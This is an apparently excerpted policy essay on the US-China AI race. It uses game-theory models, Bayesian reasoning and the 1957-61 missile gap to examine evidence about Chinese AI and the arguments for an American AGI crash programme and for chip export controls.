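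The same could happen with military AI. The Senate committee that funds the Pentagon names China as a threat, and PLA writers measure their own forces against the US military. If both countries were arming only out of fear, each would still see the other's budget growing.

### Two games

Jervis analysed the problem with two simple games in which two states choose separately between restraint and racing. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs to one state, and higher is better.

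| This state | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 4 | 4 |
| Races | Restrains | 5 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Restrains | Races | 0 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ only in the payoff for racing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does best by racing while its rival holds back. In an assurance game, each state prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects its rival to race. Jervis calls this game the Stag Hunt, after a story by Rousseau. The hunters all prefer stag to rabbit, but they can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, so a hunter who expects someone else to chase a rabbit does better to chase one too.

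If the rival races with probability *p*, racing in the prisoner's dilemma yields 5(1 − *p*) + 1*p* on average, which is 5 − 4*p*. Restraint yields 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p*, or 4 − 4*p*. Racing is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so no evidence about the rival's plans can change the choice.

In the assurance game, restraint still yields 4 − 4*p*, but racing yields 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 3 − 2*p*. Restraint is the better choice until *p* reaches one half, so evidence about the rival can now change which choice is better.

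People may therefore agree about what China is doing but disagree about whether to race it, because they disagree about which game the two countries are in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says the case for racing to AGI assumes a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the rewards, and that racing raises several risks, including the risk that the rival will race too. If so, *p* depends partly on what the United States does, and an analyst who estimates it from China's recent behaviour may be measuring a reaction to American behaviour.

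An analyst who leaves out an option can easily mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it recommended building. It left out the case where neither country built.

The result for the prisoner's dilemma also applies only if the two sides play the game once. If they face the same choice repeatedly, each can hold back for as long as the other does, and the prospect of losing this mutual restraint gives both a reason to maintain it. Evidence about the rival then matters again, because each side needs to know whether the other is still holding back.

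The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs in the table. If restraining alone were a disaster, worth −4 instead of 0, restraint in the assurance game would be the better choice only if *p* were below one sixth. Jervis thinks that fear of this outcome does the most to drive the security dilemma, and he cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead overall to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead on this weapon. Supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. The two camps could have agreed about Soviet plans and still disagreed about what to do.

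If a race between both sides is the worst outcome, evidence that the rival is racing becomes a reason for restraint. Jervis calls this game Chicken. Changing the payoff for a two-sided race in the prisoner's dilemma from 1 to −1 produces it, and restraint is then better when *p* is *above* one half. Someone who expects an AI race to end in disaster for both countries might see the choice as a game of Chicken. But in Chicken each side also gains by convincing the other that it will never back down.

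### How far evidence should move an estimate

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not estimates for China. Suppose an official believes the two countries are in the assurance game and puts the chance that the rival is racing at 40 per cent. The rival then sets up a large state investment fund. The official thinks a racing country would be 90 per cent likely to do this, and a country interested only in economic growth 70 per cent likely.

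Out of 100 such rivals, 40 would be racing, and 36 of those would have a fund. Of the 60 that were not racing, 42 would have one. So 36 of the 78 rivals with a fund would be racing, and the official should raise *p* from 0.4 to 0.46, at which restraint is still the better choice.

Suppose the official had instead found something that 90 per cent of racing countries would do but only 30 per cent of the others would, such as, perhaps, moving most of the country's best AI chips to a military laboratory. Then 36 racing countries and 18 others would fit the evidence, so *p* rises to 0.67 and racing becomes the better choice.

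| Evidence | Chance of it if the rival is racing | Chance of it if not | New *p* | Restraint pays | Racing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.40 | 2.40 | 2.20 |
| Large state fund | 90% | 70% | 0.46 | 2.15 | 2.08 |
| Chips moved to the military | 90% | 30% | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 |

State investment in AI and robotics is strong evidence that China is racing only if a racing country would be much more likely to make it than a country that isn't. China's guidance funds also back medicine, cars and green energy, so a Chinese government that cared only about growth would probably have set up many of them anyway.

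Counting the same evidence twice can change the official's choice from restraint to racing. If the official treated a second fund as new, independent evidence of the same strength, *p* would rise to 0.52 and racing would look better. But if both funds carry out the same national plan, the first already made the second likely, and *p* should hardly change. A long list of Chinese funds, subsidies and targets can therefore look like overwhelming evidence even when most of the items follow from one plan.

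Looking for a transfer of chips to the military and finding none is also evidence. It should lower *p* to 0.09 if the official was certain to notice any transfer that had happened, but only to 0.30 if the official had an even chance of noticing it.

### Two models of a dangerous race

In the games above, racing is a single choice, but a state that races also has to decide how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision for teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI.

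Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and the team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner's AI works, each losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

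Armstrong and colleagues then worked out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its safety level alone. They did this for teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, ability from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, ability from 0 to 0.5 |
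|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both cases, the race is safest when teams know neither their own ability nor their rival's. With high enmity, the danger keeps rising as they learn more, because what teams know changes which of them take risks. When teams know only their own ability, the weak ones take risks, but a weak team can win only if its rival is also weak. When everyone's ability is public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are very able. If abilities vary widely, two teams are more likely to be close in ability than to both be weak.

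When enmity is low and teams' abilities fall within a narrow range, it can be safer for those abilities to be public than private. If abilities are public, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety level that a leader with a given small lead chooses. If they are private, the same change raises a team's safety level by only a third.

In this model, the state with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. They use the term "decisiveness" for how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. In their formula, a state that is half a point ahead wins 62 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and more than 99 per cent if it is 10.

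They found that higher decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. They also found that when abilities are made public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety sharply. The second effect is larger only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in their main example. Below that level, the race is safer when abilities are public than when they are private.

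Their main historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the US government was spending heavily on the project and worrying less about safety. This fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have made it hurry anyway.

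#### What the models leave out

Both models assume that the race is already under way and that neither country can stay out. They can therefore help explain how recklessly two countries will race, but not whether either should. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that most states have never tried to build a nuclear weapon.

The models also leave out agreements. *The IAEA Solution* describes one that could enforce itself, in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Neither model lets countries spy, bluff or choose to reveal what they have, although all three were important in the Cold War. Both models assume that a disaster harms everyone equally, which may be true of an AI that nobody can control but is not true of a faulty drone. They also assume that more safety always reduces speed,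 although an army may also want its AI to be reliable because unreliable weapons lose battles.

Experimental evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants were more likely to make the unsafe choice when they fell behind or when their opponent had just made it, and less likely when they were ahead. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a simple game, so they are weak evidence about governments. Theoretical work also points to exceptions. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a country that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up, provided that it is not very capable or that the rivalry is only moderate.

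The models offer analysts of China a limited practical lesson. More accurate information about Chinese AI could make a race safer if it showed a wide gap in ability, or more dangerous if it showed a narrow one. But the assurance game concerns knowledge of what a rival will choose, rather than what it is able to do, and in that game convincing evidence of restraint makes restraint more attractive.

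### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. The difference became known as the missile gap.

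The figure of 500 had little basis. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection of histories and declassified documents, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that traces the figure to an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in 1955, American officers counted 28 bombers of a new type, and US Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. They worked out the factory's floor space from German wartime photographs, and assumed that it had two shifts of workers and that a second factory would follow. From this they estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. CIA economists then noticed from the numbers on the planes' tails that the factory was making them in batches of five, not ten. Kaplan writes that Air Force analysts abandoned the bomber estimate but applied the same figure of 500 to missiles.

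Analysts had some evidence about the missiles from tracking test flights with radar and intercepting the rockets' radio signals, and they again estimated production from factory floor space. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. In February 1960 the agencies issued a new forecast, and the Air Force added a higher one of its own for later years. The actual numbers below come from later analysis of the Soviet programme, which Bird and Bird also reprint.

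| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast of ICBMs on launchers | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Evidence already suggested that these numbers were too high. By August 1959 the Soviets had carried out 25 test flights, while American experts had expected 30 to 40. CIA analyst Roland Inlow calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find traces of such an effort. In spring 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range. But U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, so the missiles might have been elsewhere.

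Each armed service also had an interest in how many missiles the Soviets were expected to have. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. The Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money and expected about 50, which was still far too high.

Part of the argument was about what to estimate. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap. His claim relied on a change in method, as the agencies were now judging what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Senators suspected that officials had changed the method to get a more comfortable answer. The new method was better, but its estimates were still much too high.

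Satellites settled the question. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department has published. The Air Force still thought there were about 50, but there were actually four.

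#### What the United States built meanwhile

After Sputnik, the US government started or sped up about a dozen long-range weapons programmes at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that by 1961 the United States had 40 ICBMs to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. They conclude that the United States raced because it wrongly believed it was behind, and that the Soviets might have prevented this by proving how few missiles they had.

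The timing fits only part of that account. Nearly all of the 1,000 missiles came after the September 1961 estimate, when officials knew that the gap had never existed. The mistake may have started programmes that were hard to stop, but it cannot by itself explain why the build-up continued. The case also doesn't fit well with a model about safety, because the number of missiles a country builds doesn't show how carefully it builds them.

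A draft paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and blames the impression made by Soviet rocket and space successes. The CIA was defending its own record, but the argument has some merit, since the public knew about Sputnik and had not seen the secret estimates.

American analysts were right that the Soviet Union was competing. According to the 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs while they developed a better one, but they still wanted several hundred ICBMs. The estimate's forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 ICBM launchers, and the actual number was 91. The Soviets already had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe.

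So the earlier forecasts were wrong mainly about how many ICBMs there would be and how soon. A high value of *p* in the assurance game might have been reasonable all along, but the United States had several more years than it thought in which to find out whether Moscow would accept limits.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

An ICBM launcher is large, stays in one place and has one purpose, so a satellite can identify it. A satellite can also find a data centre, but it cannot show whether the computers inside are training a chatbot or planning air strikes. Satellites cannot photograph software, and an army can copy a program to thousands of drones in a day. No single technology is therefore likely to settle the argument about Chinese military AI the way the Corona satellites settled the one about missiles.

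In other ways, outsiders know much more about China than Americans knew about the Soviet Union in 1957. Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to test, and the PLA advertises some of its purchases. Outsiders therefore know the civilian side of Chinese AI fairly well, and know least about how the armed forces use it.

Governments ordered all the ICBMs, so a corrected estimate of a rival's arsenal could in principle have led directly to smaller orders. But private companies build most American AI and compete mainly with one another, so they would have reasons to keep developing it even if Washington learned that China was not racing.

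The comparison is most useful as a warning about how analysts estimate military capability. Air Force analysts forecast Soviet weapons production from factory floor space by assuming that the Soviets would use all of the space, and for the purpose the Air Force feared most. Anyone who infers military capability from a Chinese fund's target makes similar assumptions.

### Rivals that were stronger or more dangerous than they seemed

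Governments have also underestimated their rivals, the opposite of the missile gap mistake. Emery-Xu and colleagues give Sputnik as an example. The United States knew that the Soviets had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower did not make speed a priority for the American one until after Sputnik's launch. The first American satellite followed four months after Sputnik.

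Eisenhower may not have been very surprised by Sputnik. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) shows that the CIA had warned him for years about Soviet missiles and plans to go into space. By their account, the shock was mostly among the public. Sputnik is therefore better evidence that a government can discount its spies' warnings than that its spies will miss a rival's progress.

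South Africa kept its nuclear programme better hidden. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop selling it nuclear fuel, but foreign governments did not realise how advanced the programme was. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that no race followed, partly because South Africa's rivals did not know they were behind. South Africa dismantled the weapons in 1990 and 1991, so the mistake did no serious harm.

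In the 1930s, Britain misjudged what Germany wanted. Jervis writes that British leaders thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. They therefore treated an aggressor as an insecure state that concessions could satisfy. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with its place in Europe, but Jervis concludes that it helped to destroy the continent.

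## The evidence in arguments for racing and for export controls

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. More recently, researchers have used Chinese military tenders to argue for keeping American chips out of China. Both arguments start from evidence about China, but they also depend on premises about AI and the effects of American policy that Chinese spending records cannot support.

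### The commission's AGI programme

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, lists the AGI programme first among ten key recommendations. The commissioners asked Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the government's highest priority for supplies. According to the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, the rating would put the government first in line for every advanced chip Nvidia sells, but would not let it seize private property.

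USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the same report, documents China's plans to lead the world in AI, more than $150 billion of state-led investment in chips since 2014, and the PLA's interest in AI for drones, surveillance and command. It also contains much evidence that China was behind. One estimate put Chinese firms about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 67 per cent of the world's cloud computing market, while China's three largest providers had about 8 per cent. Alibaba's chairman thought Chinese AI companies were at least two years behind American ones.

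On the day the report came out, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this in the report and found none. He writes in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the report's 793 pages mention AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

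Lovely's criticism is right about the public report, and it matters because the commission, which heard testimony from 59 expert witnesses that year, had the means to find such evidence. However, the commission also received secret briefings and puts some of its findings in a classified annex, so commissioners may have known more than they published. Lovely does not claim to have shown that China was not racing. Some of his own evidence was also old, such as the Chinese State Council's 2017 AI plan, issued five years before ChatGPT.

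He also found technical mistakes, including references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These suggest careless editing but have no bearing on what China was doing. A more serious problem is the commission's definition of AGI, which covers systems "as good as or better than" people but also requires them to surpass the best human minds at every task. A system that only matched people would meet the first part of the definition but not the second.

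Lovely compares the commission's report with the missile gap. The comparison works for claims about China that go beyond the evidence, but the errors differ. The missile forecasts overstated Soviet strength, whereas the commission said openly that the United States was ahead in most of what AI requires. The commission's error was leaving Helberg's claim about China's goal unsupported.

#### The replies

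Two commissioners defended the recommendation in an interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans with a strong new model. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the programme, said the United States should assume that China could be further ahead than anyone thought, rather than wait for intelligence agencies to discover this. Randall Schriver said he would be more worried if Americans were "complacent and asleep at the switch".

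This is a reasonable argument for being prepared. But no evidence could count against the assumption that China may always be further ahead than it looks. That assumption would therefore justify a crash programme in any year and against any capable rival. It would equally justify spending more on finding out what China is doing, which is far cheaper than a crash programme.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern responded differently, in a comment that Lovely added to his article. Gwern relayed the impressions of Steve Hsu, who has long predicted that China would overtake the West in science and had recently met officials, researchers and investors there. Gwern took these impressions to mean that the Chinese were not racing to build AGI and did not want to, and that they expected to let Americans pay for the breakthroughs, catch up within a few years, and profit by producing the technology cheaply.

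Hsu's own words are less clear-cut. In a transcript quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower*, he describes "quiet confidence" that China would not fall far behind "in the race for AGI" and mentions national plans to build data centres and make the chips for them. This is consistent with a country that intends to stay close to the leader, rather than one that is running a crash programme or is indifferent to the race. However, the evidence is one traveller's account of private conversations in 2024.

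#### What became of the recommendation

Congress does not appear to have created the programme. In November 2025 President Trump ordered a national effort that the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI, not to race to build AGI.

The commission changed its emphasis. None of the ten priorities it published in 2025 was an AGI project, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, though one was classified and concerned advanced technologies including AI. The commission now publicly called for a crash programme in quantum computing, with a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) mentions AI in its introduction mainly as one of several technologies that could help China's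 armed forces. The commission's 2026 report drew attention for its findings on the PLA and Nvidia chips.

### Racing for a decisive advantage

The case for racing does not depend on China being ahead. Transformer reports that under the Biden administration, many officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting dominance over everyone else. If they were right, even a country that is comfortably ahead has a reason to hurry, because it could never recover from coming second.

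The argument has five premises, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Premise | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| China wants to lead the world in AI | Strong, from its own national plans |
| China might reach AGI before the United States | Some: capable companies, but less computing power and little sign of a state crash programme |
| The first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage | None directly; supporters rely on theory and historical comparisons |
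| A US crash programme would make China less likely to be first | Disputed, because China might respond with its own |
| The United States would be better off for having raced | Depends on the risks of racing, which the commission did not weigh |

Records of Chinese state investment are relevant only to the first two premises. Even a complete account of Beijing's AI spending could not show whether AGI would bring lasting dominance.

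The commission's chapter asserts that a lead in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power, but it does not show that AGI is such a technology. Critics have reasons to doubt that it is, such as how briefly the American nuclear monopoly lasted. Gwern asks what the United States would do if it won the race by a year or two. It could sabotage Chinese AI with cyberattacks, threaten air strikes, sell China access, or enjoy faster economic growth until China caught up. The first two options risk a war, and the others give up the dominance that was the reason for racing.

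A supporter could answer that AGI might widen the leader's advantage by doing AI research faster than people can, so that a rival a year behind never catches up. Nuclear weapons could not design better nuclear weapons, so the nuclear comparison is weaker than critics suggest. But this answer holds only if the leader's AGI keeps improving quickly and the rival cannot steal or copy it. Chinese investment figures provide no evidence on either condition.

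Like Scharre, the Hyperdimensional article suggests that electricity may be a better comparison for AI than a weapon. It also expresses doubt that the United States would win a race run by governments. China can build power stations and data centres quickly, and its government could order companies to pool their chips. It had not done so, but an American crash programme might persuade it to.

The last premise is easy to miss. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* distinguishes ending a race better off than China from ending it better off than if there had been no race. The United States could achieve the first without the second.

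Whether racing is worthwhile depends heavily on China's response, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without a crash programme there is a 10 per cent chance that China reaches AGI first, and that racing cuts this to 5 per cent but adds 2 percentage points to the chance of an AI disaster that harms everyone. Let *L* be the loss to the United States if China is first and *D* the loss from a disaster. Racing is worthwhile if 0.05*L* is greater than 0.02*D*, which means *L* has to be more than 40 per cent of *D*. Many Americans would accept that it is. But if China responds by racing too, the programme might cut China's chance of being first only from 10 to 9 per cent. The loss from China being first would then have to be more than twice the loss from a disaster that harms everyone.

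Evidence about whether China is racing matters even to people who accept the decisive advantage argument. If China is not racing, it starts with a smaller chance of being first, and an American programme could do more harm by provoking it into racing.

### Racing for a steady military gain

A more modest argument does not depend on AGI. On this view, AI will make armed forces somewhat better each year at planning, finding targets and moving supplies, and the side that adopts it faster will have an advantage. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that best integrates new technology into its forces "wins".

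The public evidence fits this argument much better. PLA tenders and journals show that the Chinese military wants AI for all these purposes, but not how well its AI works. American planners can reasonably prepare for the possibility that it works, as they would for a new Chinese missile with an uncertain range.

But this argument supports different policies from the commission's. In its summary of the tender study by Probasco and colleagues, CSET recommends investing in ways to deceive Chinese sensors, reforming defence purchasing, and experimenting more quickly with AI in the US armed forces. It also recommends talks with China about AI systems that advise commanders. None of these measures requires AGI, and as the Hyperdimensional article notes, several of the military uses in the commission's chapter, such as autonomous drones and better target recognition, are unlikely to depend on huge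 general-purpose models.

A gradual advantage also doesn't justify the same haste. If an army that gets a drone system six months late only goes without better drones for those six months, it can spend some of that time on testing. Taking serious risks to be first makes sense only if whoever comes second can never catch up. People who cite PLA tenders as a reason to race to AGI are combining the better evidence for a gradual advantage with the higher stakes of a permanent one.

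### From American chips to Chinese tenders

The case for export controls begins with two ways that McFaul and Bresnick say American chips can help the PLA. A Chinese company such as DeepSeek can train a model on American-designed chips, and a PLA unit can then ask a contractor to build a system around that model. The PLA can also get the chips itself. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that limiting China's access to chips would slow the development of its best commercial models and therefore the PLA's adoption of AI. CSET's summary of the earlier tender study likewise suggests that looser controls would help China develop military AI.

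| Step in the argument | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies train leading models on US-designed chips | Good |
| PLA units want these models and chips | Good, from tenders |
| The PLA gets what it asks for | Partial: a few known purchases, no totals |
| Export controls reduce China's computing power | Fairly good, despite smuggling and rented chips |
| Less computing power makes the PLA much weaker | Little |

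Some of the requests are for computing time or servers rather than chips alone. In July 2024, a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours (a measure of processing time) on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips as well. A year later, another tender was for a server with Nvidia H20s to run simulations, which McFaul and Bresnick think could include modelling weapons.

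According to 吳 (2026), in *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*, the commission's 2026 report also cites procurement records from 2019 to 2025 in which organisations linked to the PLA sought several generations of Nvidia's best chips, for purposes including cyber security and nuclear simulation. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under US sanctions, recently bought H200 chips and rented computing power. The purchase is stronger evidence than a tender because the university got the chips, although universities also have civilian uses for them. Many news articles covered these findings, including AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) and Stan's *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (2026), but all were reporting the same document.

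Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and does not need them. The tenders show that some PLA units at least want them. But McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that many of the same documents require domestic technology.

#### Do military uses need much computing?

The PLA might need far fewer chips than the companies whose models it uses. The commission wrote in 2024 that the computing needed for national security was "likely a fraction" of what the commercial market needed. One PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s. Controls that keep hundreds of thousands of chips out of China could make its companies much less competitive without stopping someone from smuggling in sixteen chips for a laboratory like that one.

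This is a good objection to controls meant to deny the PLA chips directly, but it is weaker against controls meant to limit the Chinese companies that may supply its models. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing, so if the PLA gets its language models from these companies, it gets better ones when they have more chips. How much it gains from having the best model instead of last year's depends on the task. Last year's is probably enough for translation or summarising reports, but a better model could matter a lot for finding weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks.

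USCC's working paper *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China's factories generate industrial data as they use AI, and that freely available models reduce the computing power they need to use it. Even successful controls on training chips might therefore not stop China from gaining an advantage in manufacturing. The paper is about industry, but the point also applies to an army that runs downloaded models on modest hardware.

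#### Do controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Export controls also give Chinese buyers a reason to switch to domestic suppliers. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have an incentive to build its own. The commission, which wants stricter enforcement of controls, acknowledged in 2024 that controls, together with China's own ambitions, had spurred the Chinese chip industry to develop faster.

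The commission cited Huawei's phones as a warning. In 2019 the United States cut the company off from the licensed version of Google's Android. Five years later, Huawei's own operating system was running on more than 900 million devices. McFaul and Bresnick note that the Chinese company Zhipu reportedly trains AI models on Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to use more domestic chips to run theirs.

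But making a phone system is easier than making the most advanced chips, and the commission still found Chinese chips well behind in 2026. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), it called China's shortage of computing power significant and attributed it mainly to American controls. Beijing was also pursuing self-reliance before the strictest controls and would almost certainly continue if they ended. Controls may have sped up Chinese chipmaking while leaving China with less computing power for now. The sooner the United States expects military AI to matter most, the more reason it has to accept a stronger Chinese chip industry later.

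### Distillation

Chinese companies can also benefit from American AI without buying chips, through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's report on the advisory. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it in talks with the Americans as a standard technique.

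The advisory strengthens the claim that American technology reaches the PLA, since PLA tenders name models from companies on the list. It also complicates the argument about chips. One US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. If so, tighter chip controls would leave the main cause in place. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation just one of several factors. Distillation also requires computing power, so chip controls still limit it to some extent.

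The accusation is about commercial behaviour and is not evidence that the six companies intended to help the PLA, because a company that only wanted to sell a cheaper chatbot would also have reason to copy a better one.

### Chip export policy in late 2026

American policy on chip exports has moved in both directions. In December 2025 the Trump administration created a way for Nvidia to get licences to sell its H200 chip to China. 吳 reports that in November 2026 Nvidia said it was halting shipments of that generation's permitted chips to China.

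That same month the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted to close a large gap in the controls. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but apparently they could legally rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. BIS (2026) says its new rule will stop companies from using remote access to get round the existing restrictions.

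The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

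The limit suits a policy aimed at companies that train large models. The sixteen chips that the PLA laboratory wanted are about 2 per cent of that limit. Other American rules require a licence to sell those chips to China, but a data centre abroad could rent out the same amount of computing without triggering the new rule if the customer hid its link to the military. The new rule therefore does more to stop the military from getting AI through commercial models than to stop small military projects.

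The commission had recommended in 2025 that the United States rent out access to controlled chips instead of selling them. This is compatible with the new rule, because a provider that knows its customer can cut off access to a rented chip but cannot take back one it has sold. The approach fails if Chinese customers can rent through companies that hide who they are.

### How companies have used the China race

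Many of the people who tell Washington about Chinese AI stand to gain from how it responds. Transformer's article, which draws on a forthcoming paper, describes how American technology companies have used the race with China to seek contracts, lighter regulation and looser or tighter export controls.

| Company or group | How it used China | What it wanted or stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | A full-page newspaper advertisement saying America "must win the AI war" | More military AI; it won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 |
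| Palantir | Warnings that either America or its adversaries will own AI | A larger Pentagon AI budget; it won contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| OpenAI | More than 30 mentions of China in its advice on the 2025 AI plan | Faster data-centre building and looser copyright rules, among other things |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | A website saying a California safety bill would "let China take the lead" | Defeat of the bill |
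| Nvidia | The claim that America wins by sharing its technology | Fewer limits on chip sales |

Some of their claims were also doubtful. Wang told the House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. That is almost certainly wrong for public and private spending combined, because American companies spend far more, and nobody has reliable totals for government spending alone. Transformer also recounts that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, but one official later decided it was a sales pitch.

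Helberg also had a possible interest, since Transformer describes him as an adviser to Palantir's chief executive. That is a reason to ask for the evidence behind his claim about AGI, as Lovely did, but such an interest would not make the claim false if the evidence existed.

A claim can be true even when the speaker has a stake in it. Suppose a company that wants a contract is 95 per cent likely to say that China is racing, whether or not China is. Its statement is then no evidence either way. Someone who put the chance that China is racing at 40 per cent should keep it there, and would be wrong to lower it to 20 per cent because of the company's motive. It makes sense to set the statement aside and examine any documents or figures that come with it, since anyone can check those regardless of who supplied them.

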